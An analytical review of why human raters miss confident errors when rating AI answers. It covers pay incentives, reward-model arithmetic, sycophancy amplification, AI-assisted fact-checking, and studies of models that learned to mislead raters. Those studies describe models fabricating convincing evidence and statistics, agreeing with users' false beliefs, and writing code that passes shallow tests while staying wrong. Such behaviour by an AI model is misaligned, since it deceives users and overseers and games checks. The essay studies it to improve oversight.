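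Ho and colleagues think this happened because workers didn't know how well they had to do to be paid at all. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work, and the worker then loses the fee and part of her reputation. She has more reason to take care when $1.50 is at stake instead of $0.50. The researchers tested the idea by telling some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake, which was easy because the first one appeared before line three. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee.

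So removing a threat to people's pay can make them less careful if they have no other reason to check closely. Higher pay would make raters check more if they expect to lose their jobs for missing a false claim, but hurry more if they expect to lose them for being slow.

### Bonuses for finding errors

Ho and colleagues also offered some proofreaders a $1 bonus that they would get only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group found 1.3 more mistakes than people with no bonus, about the same gain as when everyone got the dollar. The conditional bonus cost less, since the average worker earned $0.97 instead of $1.50.

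The bonus's effect depended on its size and on how many mistakes workers had to find to earn it. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found seemed to work about equally well. Requiring all of them produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

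The researchers then tried three other tasks. In each, they compared a $1 bonus for good work with no bonus, and looked at whether people who took longer did better.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes a minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Saying whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | More correct answers |
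| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No clear relation | No significant change from 95.2% accuracy |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | 400 | No clear relation | No significant change from 75.4% accuracy |

People had little room to improve on the handwriting, and although they had plenty on the accented speech, trying harder didn't help those who couldn't make out the words. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus improves only work that responds to effort. They cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which found a similar pattern. They also cite an earlier test by Harris, in which bonuses led people judging the relevance of résumés to take longer and do better.

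Fact-checking is probably like the proofreading task when a rater can find and understand a source, and like the accented speech task when she can't. A bonus might get her to look up when the first telegraph cable carried a message, but it won't enable her to judge a proof in algebraic geometry. Wen and colleagues paid their raters for accuracy, and the raters were still often wrong.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a firm can check whether a task suits a bonus by running a small trial at fixed pay and seeing whether slower workers do better. By that test, the reviewing task in *Bias in the Loop* would be a poor candidate. But the results can be misleading if nobody in the trial opens a source, because rereading an answer may not improve accuracy even when a search would settle the matter.

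How the firm decides who was right also matters. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to the summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers in the control group got an average of 2.08 answers right. Two schemes raised that average by almost half an answer. One penalized workers who disagreed with others, and the other rewarded them for thinking about how others would respond.

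This kind of pay has the same weakness as an agreement score. It works when most raters can tell which answer is correct, but if most had picked the confident telegraph answer, it would have penalized the rater who found out about the 1858 cable.

### An experiment on time and tone together

None of these experiments tests whether haste makes raters prefer confident errors. To do that, researchers would have to vary both the time limit and the assertiveness of answers they already know to be true or false. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does both, though one could be easy to miss because the literature spans several fields. Of these two factors, Hosking and colleagues varied only assertiveness and Bago and colleagues only time, so the link between haste and the preference for confident answers is inferred from separate results.

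*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) bears only indirectly on whether more time helps, because it studied how the length of an AI's answer affects people's ability to spot errors. Participants judged whether an AI's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct, and they generally followed the AI. Longer answers also take longer to read, and the study didn't separate the effects of length and time, so the paper recommends that future work limit or record people's time.

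Researchers could run a direct test with existing methods. They could take questions with known answers and write two versions of each wrong answer, one confident and one cautious, that make the same factual claims. Raters would have either three or fifteen minutes to compare one version with a correct answer. This design would vary the tone without changing the number of errors, whereas Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions changed both.

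The formula from earlier, *W* = *a*(1 − *vd*), shows how the results could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose raters who don't check pick the wrong answer 60% of the time when it is confident and 40% when it is cautious. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody checks when given three minutes and everybody does when given fifteen. The table shows how often the wrong answer would win.

| Wrong answer | 3 minutes | 15 minutes, if 80% of checks expose the error | 15 minutes, if confidence cuts that to 30% |
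|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 12% | 42% |
| Cautious | 40% | 8% | 8% |

If pace is the main problem, extra time should shrink the gap between the two tones from 20 points to four. If confident prose also makes the checks less effective, the gap should grow to 34 points. Raters with fifteen minutes might not check either, and then the figures would stay close to those in the first column, apart from any gain from thinking longer. The researchers would have to record searches and opened pages to tell whether raters skipped the checks or checked and were still fooled.

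The cost would be small by industry standards. To reliably detect a 10-point change in the gap between the tones, the researchers would need about 780 comparisons for each of the four combinations of time and tone. At $16 an hour, wages would total about $7,500 if every rater used her full time. The researchers would actually need more comparisons, and so more money, because comparisons by the same rater or about the same question provide less information than independent ones.

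## Do unchecked comparisons change what the model learns?

An experiment on raters can show how often a wrong answer wins a comparison, but not whether the chatbot ends up worse, because the choices first pass through a reward model and a round of training, and either can shrink or enlarge the error. Some algebra shows that a modest change in how much raters check can reverse the direction in which training pushes the model. Evidence from trained models is weaker. Nobody seems to have collected hurried and careful judgements of the same answers and trained a model on each set, and the best-known study of people misled by a trained model has serious faults.

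### When the wrong answer wins most comparisons

Take only those pairs in which one answer is confident and wrong and the other is cautious and correct. With a checking rate *v*, a detection rate *d* and a surface preference *a*, the wrong answer wins a share *a*(1 − *vd*) of them. It wins more than half when

$$a(1 - vd) > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad vd < 1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

The product *vd* is the share of comparisons in which the rater checks and finds the truth. If *a* is 0.7, an illustrative value, the wrong answer wins most comparisons whenever that share is below 29%. This threshold is well under half because raters who don't check still pick the correct answer 30% of the time. With a weaker preference of 0.6, the threshold falls to 17%. If *a* is 0.5 or less, wrong answers never win a majority, even if no one checks.

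The table uses *a* = 0.7 and illustrative values for the other two rates. The last column gives the score gap that a reward model would learn from individual choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive gap means the wrong answer scores higher.

| Checking rate | Detection rate | Wrong answer wins | Wrong answer wins a majority vote of three | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 35% | 28% | –0.62 |
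| 10% | 100% | 63% | 69% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 60% | 49% | 49% | –0.04 |
| 10% | 60% | 66% | 73% | 0.65 |

In the earlier example, a rater could check at most 50% of comparisons with a target of six an hour, and at most 10% with a target of ten. With those numbers, if every check succeeds, the correct answer stays ahead at seven an hour but falls behind at eight. A manager who watches only output would not notice this change.

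A majority vote favors whichever answer raters already choose more often. If three raters choose independently and each picks the wrong answer with probability *W*, at least two of them pick it with probability 3*W*² − 2*W*³. Voting therefore lowers an error rate of 35% to 28% but raises one of 63% to 69%, and with five raters the rates would be 24% and 73%. The score gap stays at 0.53 if the firm passes all three choices to the developer, but it grows to 0.80 if the firm passes on only the majority's verdict, so a step meant as quality control would make the reward model worse. Voting changes less when some errors fool nearly everyone and others fool nobody, because one rater would then have given the same verdict as three.

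The third row of the table is close to a tie because raters check only half the comparisons and only 60% of their checks succeed. Together, these problems let the wrong answer win 49% of the time. If raters checked every comparison and 60% of checks succeeded, it would win 28% of the time. If they checked half and every check succeeded, it would win 35%. To keep the correct answer ahead, raters have to check at least 29% of comparisons when checks always work, 48% when they work 60% of the time, and 95% when they work 30% of the time. If fewer than about 29% of checks work, the wrong answer wins more often even when raters check every comparison.

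### What a reward model can learn from checks

A real batch of comparisons also contains pairs in which the confident answer is correct. Suppose these make up half the batch, raters who don't check pick the confident answer 70% of the time in both kinds of pair, and every check identifies the correct answer. At a checking rate of 10%, raters pick the confident answer 63% of the time when it is wrong and 73% of the time when it is right. At a checking rate of 50%, they pick it 35% of the time when it is wrong and 85% of the time when it is right.

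A reward model that can detect both tone and truth can give points for each. If confidence is worth *c* points and truth is worth *t*, the confident answer leads by *c* − *t* when it is wrong and by *c* + *t* when it is right. The table lists the values that fit the raters' choices.

| Checking rate | Points for confidence | Points for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
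| 50% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Checks work mostly by adding a reward for being right. Raising the checking rate from 10% to 50% makes that reward about five times as large, but lowers the reward for confidence by only about a quarter.

Fact-checking can teach a reward model to prefer correct answers only if the model can tell which answers are right. If it can't, it has to fit all the raters' choices using tone alone. Confident answers win 68% of all comparisons when raters check 10% of them and 60% when they check half, so the model gives confidence 0.75 points in the first case and 0.41 in the second. It would stop rewarding confidence only if raters checked every comparison. Raters' checks can teach a reward model to use facts it already knows, but they would do much less good for a figure in an obscure report that it has never seen.

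### Why more labels leave the shift in place

Errors in one direction don't average out, however many labels a developer buys, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how much of the shift remains. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that raters prefer one answer over another under normal conditions, and let δ be the change in that chance under strained ones. If a share *f* of the labels comes from strained conditions, the reward model sees a preference of

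$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

More labels only measure *p̄* more precisely.

Their hypothesis, which they haven't tested, is about raters distressed by what they have to read, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that shifts many raters' choices in the same direction, including a short time limit. In the illustration, raters who check half of their comparisons pick the wrong answer 35% of the time, and those who check one in ten pick it 63% of the time. If hurried teams supply a fifth of the labels, raters pick the wrong answer 41% of the time overall, whether the batch has ten thousand labels or ten million.

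The formula also shows that a few hurried teams can't reverse the result on their own. With these numbers, they would have to supply more than 54% of the labels before wrong answers won most comparisons. Below that share, they only reduce correct answers' lead. A tight target does the most damage when it applies to nearly everyone on a project, which is plausible where one contractor supplies most of the raters.

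Raters who share an employer, a timer and a set of instructions probably also make similar choices. This doesn't change the average shift, but a thousand such raters represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. The standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between their choices within the group. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

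### How a score gap changes the chatbot's answers

If the last stage of training reaches its ideal end point, the chance of answer *y* becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the chance that the original chatbot gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the answer's score, λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot, and *Z* makes the chances add up to 1. A score gap of *g* between two answers multiplies their relative odds by *e*<sup>*g*/λ</sup>, which is about 8 when *g* is 0.53 and λ is 0.25.

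Suppose the original chatbot gives only two answers to the telegraph question, the confident wrong one 20% of the time and the cautious correct one 80% of the time. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the wrong one, again with *a* = 0.7 and checks that always succeed.

| Penalty (λ) | Wrong answers if raters check 10% | Wrong answers if raters check 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12% |
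| 0.5 | 42% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Under 0.1% |

A strong penalty limits both the harm from bad ratings and the benefit from good ones. With a weak penalty, training turns a moderate difference between two groups of raters into nearly opposite chatbots. Even slight shifts can matter. If strain moves raters from an even split to 53%, the gap is 0.12, which at a penalty of 0.25 multiplies the odds by 1.6. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, real training only approximates this end point, and someone would have to measure how far it goes.

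Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the same stage in more detail. They study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief, but their results hold for any behaviour an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of the original chatbot's answers has the behaviour, training changes that share by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>*r*/λ</sup> among answers that have the behaviour, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average among those that don't.

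The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the chatbot almost always gives the same answer. If it already gives the correct telegraph answer 99% of the time, an eightfold increase in the odds of the wrong answer raises its probability from 1% to about 8%, compared with a rise from 20% to 68% in the earlier example. Bad ratings therefore do the most harm on questions the chatbot is unsure about. Those are probably also the questions raters are least able to judge without looking something up.

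The averages *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> also depend heavily on the highest scores. Suppose every correct answer scores 0, nine in ten wrong answers score –0.5, and the rest are persuasive enough to score 1. Training with a penalty of 1 makes wrong answers rarer, but a penalty of 0.25 multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by more than five, and nearly all the wrong answers are then persuasive ones. A developer who compared average scores would wrongly expect training with the lower penalty to help, because wrong answers average –0.35 before training and correct ones average 0.

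Shapira and colleagues also show that counting votes can give a misleading picture of which answers score higher. If the reward model fits every pair exactly, the average score gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, which gives near-unanimous votes heavy weight. Suppose the wrong answer gets 60% of the votes in each of nine pairs, but only 1% in a tenth, where its error is obvious. Wrong answers then win 54% of the votes overall but score slightly lower on average. The threshold derived earlier therefore applies to pairs that resemble one another. In a mixed batch, a few errors that nearly every rater catches can offset many narrow wins for wrong answers, at least in the average score.

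### A test with agreeable answers

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above truth. They took factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge a reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

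They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a substitute for training that takes less computation. As the number of answers per prompt grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The chatbot also agreed with the user more after reinforcement learning than before it.

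This supports the claim that a score gap affects the chatbot's behaviour, and the reward models are more recent than those in most studies of raters. The result doesn't show what causes the gap. The researchers attribute it to a bias in raters' preferences, but they didn't watch anyone rate, so the bias could reflect haste, a wish to be supportive, or a mistaken belief that the rater shares with the user. On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, and selecting by score made the answers more truthful.

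If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. It would apply to public voting sites, where people judge replies to their own questions.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing the behaviour, which is to subtract points from every answer that agrees with a false belief. Developers would need a reliable way to spot such answers, which the researchers admit is hard. Ordinary factual errors are even harder to spot. A program can often detect agreement from the text of the conversation, but to detect a false date it needs the correct one, which the rater didn't look up.

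### A model that misled people who had time limits

The most direct evidence about people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, ICLR 2025). They trained models with ordinary methods, without telling them to deceive anyone, then tested whether people could still spot the models' mistakes.

One task was reading comprehension, in which Llama-2-7B answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other was programming, in which Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a short Python program to solve a puzzle. Both models are small and now old, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

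They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had started with 45 and 20, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own inputs. For reading, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programming, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

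Nobody told the raters whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table gives their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
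|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with untimed human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, with votes from a public website | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, with two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the reward came from untimed judgements, raters were wrong more often than chance. Most individual raters got worse in all three tests, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

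The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often gave arguments for both options or made up evidence that didn't fit. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters struggled to follow, so they relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

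### How far the time limit explains the result

Two features of the study suggest that pace wasn't the whole cause. One of the reading rewards came from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and training on it still made the model more misleading. The raters also did worse on the trained model's output even though they had money at stake and tried at least as hard. In the reading task they used the full three minutes on both versions of the model. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

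But constant effort doesn't mean the raters had enough time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 3,750 words. Reading that much takes about 16 minutes at an ordinary speed, so a rater with three minutes could read less than a fifth of the passage. She might find a quotation, but she could rarely rule out that another part of the passage contradicted the argument. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so nobody knows how many of the wrong answers the same people would have caught in half an hour.

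The programming raters had more opportunity to check, and most programs were tested in some way. The tests often missed the trained model's mistakes because those mistakes lay outside the simple cases the raters tried. In the earlier notation, training had lowered *d*. A detection rate measured on one chatbot can therefore be too high for its successor, and raters would have to check more often or more thoroughly just to keep wrong answers from becoming more common.

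### The faults in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the study and reports problems in its code. The reward models in the reading task were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right and could reward it only for sounding right.

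The model in training also received little of each passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, under a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text still contained enough to settle the question, and the answer was no for 86–88% of the examples. When they reran the original code, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It had little chance of being right, so it could increase its reward only by being persuasive.

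Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version that used website votes with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in the whole passage. They gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the new model but removed the full text, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

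Wen's team told the critics that the missing text was part of the design, because real judges also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions this and claims to study ordinary training. Their argument is stronger on that point, since a developer would treat missing text as a bug. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they doubt that this study shows how strongly it happens in a normal setup.

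The fault is still informative about checking, because a reward model without the passage is in the same position as a rater who never opens the source. In the original experiment, the reward model could not check answers, and the model being trained learned to sound right. When the critics restored the passage, the trained model learned to give correct answers much more often. The comparison isn't clean, because the critics gave the passage to both models, and a model that can read the passage should do better under almost any reward.

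The fault also weakens the evidence from untimed judgements. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen explained that the people who made them had not seen the whole story either, although they had some other help. Unlimited time is of little use to someone judging an argument about a text they can't read, so these judgements provide little evidence of what raters would do with both the time and the source.

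The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether raters would still accept most of the wrong answers from the repaired model. They also didn't rerun the version with untimed judgements. No one seems to have published a full repeat with human raters and a model from 2025 or 2026.

### What shallow tests taught the programming model

The programming result has held up better, partly because it has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that confused raters, but the team didn't retrain this model.

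The model's reward was a simple imitation of how people check programs. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 easy tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness had a weaker correlation with human verdicts, at 0.49.

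In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. Both programs were wrong, but the rater caught the error only in the untrained model's program, which failed the first test she tried.

The researchers also trained a version that earned a reward only by passing every official test, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. Its programs became more accurate, whereas the model that had to pass two easy tests got better at passing easy tests. Raters' false positive rate also rose much less than with the two easy tests. This comparison is the closest anyone has come to varying how thoroughly a judge checks and then looking at the trained model. Software ran the tests in both cases, so the difference came from the depth of the checks, not from raters' tiredness or taste for confident prose.

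## Can checking be made cheap enough or paid for?

If raters miss errors because of the pace of the work, developers could pay them for the time checking takes or for being right. If raters miss errors because they trust confident answers, they need help finding the evidence. People who rely on quality control might correct raters' choices afterwards or have software do the judging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieved sources where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. These remedies differ widely in cost and in the evidence that they work.

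### Paying by the hour

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained a language model on human ratings bought from Scale AI, which changed its quality systems partly to deliver them very fast. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI paid people "an hourly wage, regardless of the number of comparisons completed", so raters didn't lose pay by spending ten minutes on a check.

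OpenAI still required new raters to meet a minimum speed, as well as a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. It also usually bought only one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible, although it found that the majority vote of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

On one subset, raters agreed with the researchers about as often (77%) as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Hourly pay may have helped, but so may the training, feedback and shared chat room, and OpenAI didn't compare ways of paying. The raters also had the original posts and articles in front of them, so they could check the summaries without searching for anything.

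*WebGPT* (2021), in which OpenAI trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, came closer to paying for fact-checks. Raters again earned an hourly wage, and a comparison took them about ten minutes. In the full procedure, they read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. OpenAI required every step only 10% of the time and otherwise made most of them optional.

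When rating answers for training, these raters passed a claim if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not ask them to do independent research, which it thought would be difficult and subjective. But when it compared the finished model's answers with human-written ones from Reddit, it told raters to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them.

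The project collected 21,548 comparisons. At ten minutes each and $16 an hour, the wages would come to about $57,000, twice the cost of five-minute skims. The actual bill was probably higher, since most of the raters had degrees. But OpenAI trained the reward model only on the raters' final choices, and its attempts to add their other judgements didn't significantly improve the model's accuracy.

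A firm could also make checking a separate paid task. *SQuALITY* (2022), a set of summaries of long documents, paid freelancers $13 for each writing task and $8 for each review, plus bonuses. At $16 an hour, $8 pays for half an hour of reviewing. These reviewers weren't looking up facts, but the arrangement suits fact-checking because it lets the employer count completed checks as well as finished comparisons. The lack of such a measure was the difficulty in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

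Paying people per check could lead them to rush the checks too, unless the firm also asks for proof of the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes software that required such proof from people writing example fact-checks. It rejected any check that cited no evidence for a claim, or that quoted words missing from the search results. Software like this can't verify that a quotation settles the question, but it makes skipping the search much harder.

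### Paying for right answers

Developers could instead pay a bonus for accuracy and let raters choose their own pace. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple contract of this kind. The company pays a base wage, uses gold questions to estimate each rater's effort, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

The bonus encourages checking only if it is harder to win without checking. Let *q*<sub>c</sub> be the chance that a rater who checks everything wins it, and *q*<sub>s</sub> the chance that a rater who only skims does. If checking costs her *C* in forgone pay, it is worth her while when the bonus *B* satisfies

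$$(q_c - q_s)\,B > C$$

Suppose the earlier batch of 96 comparisons includes five gold questions, and any rater who fails fewer than two of them gets the bonus. At the same piece rate as before, a rater who checks all 96 comparisons gives up $288.

| Gold questions | Skimmer wins the bonus | Rater who checks wins it | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers are obvious | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | About $75,000 |
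| Wrong answers are plausible | 9% | 89% | $360 |

With obvious gold questions, no realistic bonus would pay for even one check, because skimmers earn it almost every time. With plausible ones, the bonus is still two and a half times the base pay for the batch, but the firm would spend an average of $4.83 on each checked comparison. That is not much more than the $4.50 that fifteen minutes would cost at the $18 an hour a skimmer earns.

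Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model to choose gold questions, taking the pairs on which it is most certain. They argue that good gold questions need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's choice matched the human choice on more than 90% of these pairs.

This method may well select questions that raters can answer without checking. When people and a reward model readily agree on a pair, a quick reading is often enough to judge it. If both favor confident prose, the answer key could be wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the list, which would help if the experts looked up the facts. In their experiment with 90 people, questions chosen this way separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than planted instructions such as "Please select the first option", but the experiment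 didn't test this problem.

Adding gold questions also helps less when raters can adjust their effort. If effort were fixed, mistakes about who deserved the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of questions *n*. But a rater who knows that a longer test is more reliable can reduce her effort until she only just passes. Liu and colleagues show that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 10 questions to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

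*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes a similar contract, which pays a rater more when their average agreement passes a threshold. Such a contract can pay raters for checking facts only if the firm measures their agreement with someone who checked.

Jain and colleagues tested an accuracy bonus on real fact-checking. Participants could search the web to judge whether single sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. One group could double an hour's pay by completing at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy. On the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure of, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

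These participants earned an hourly wage and had instructions to put quality before quantity. They had less reason to rush than a rater on a piece rate, so the result doesn't show that a bonus would fail at a firm that pays for speed. It does suggest that further payment adds little once checking no longer costs raters money.

### Making each check shorter

A tool that cut a ten-minute check to two minutes would lower its cost to a rater on a piece rate from $3 to 60 cents. If she had to complete ten comparisons an hour and spent five minutes skimming each one, the tool would let her check up to 50% of them instead of 10%. If the target were eight an hour, she could use the tool to check all of them.

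Raters could save time on code if the rating screen ran both programs automatically. They would skip most of the setup and only have to choose inputs and read the results. But running a program doesn't always reveal what is wrong with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors review code in which others had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write criticisms of answers, still caught substantially more of the bugs than they did.

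McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap first to the reviewers' shorter comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. More time might have lengthened the comments but would have helped less with the other two. Fifty minutes of work costs $13.33 at $16 an hour, and experienced programmers usually earn more than that hourly rate.

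CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. These results are from 2024, and newer models are much better at code.

A rater can split a prose answer into claims and judge them separately. The 1866 telegraph answer makes at least two claims, a true one that the *Great Eastern* landed a cable at Heart's Content on 27 July and a false one that this cable carried the first message. A rater who has to judge each claim is less likely to accept the false one because the other is true.

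Splitting makes each check simpler but creates many more checks. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants who received evidence from an AI judged 14.8 sentences an hour. Two 500-word answers contain about 50 sentences if the average sentence has 20 words. Checking them all at that speed would take more than three hours and cost about $54 at $16 an hour.

Jain and colleagues reduced the amount of human checking by letting an AI decide the easier cases. They built it from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and trained it to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. People then judged only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where 62% or fewer of the valid runs agreed.

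At this rate, a rater would have about seven of the 50 sentences left to check, which would take her half an hour and cost $8, plus the cost of running the AI. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when several people, helped by the AI's evidence, judged each uncertain sentence by majority vote. Based on the average accuracy of individual raters, it would have been about 89.8% with one person per sentence.

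The method misses errors that the AI makes confidently. The reported figures imply that the AI made mistakes on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would have reviewed. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

### When raters lean on the assistant

Jain and colleagues varied how much of the AI's work people saw. The table gives average individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

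| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to accept both, even when the AI was wrong. Showing people only quotations improved their accuracy overall but did not significantly change it on the sentences the AI got wrong. This suggests that some kinds of help can keep confident prose from misleading people, and that designers should show raters the sources and leave out the verdict. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce people's reliance on the AI when they could see its verdict.

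Showing people two AI arguments, one for each verdict, stopped this over-reliance but also removed the benefit. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from the accuracy of people working alone. The arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, so people may have ignored them.

In a later round, when participants had more experience, quotations no longer helped. Unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but participants had also slowed down, from 25.2 sentences an hour in the first round to an average of 13.0 across the later experiments, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on each sentence.

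Results with newer models are less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on factual questions, long documents, difficult reasoning and spotting deception. Letting people answer when the AI was unsure raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

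Xu and colleagues also had the AI split some of the questions it was least sure of into smaller ones, then asked people to answer the smaller ones it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, a set of questions that require searching, and by 25 points on questions about long documents. It didn't improve on detecting deception, probably because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive. The samples were small, with at most 30 questions from FACTS Search.

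Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found clearer signs of over-reliance in 35,613 judgements by 416 raters. Groups of three raters working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Groups that saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, were right on only 20.6%, even though the researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting its first choice. The change was easy to miss in the overall accuracy, which fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%.

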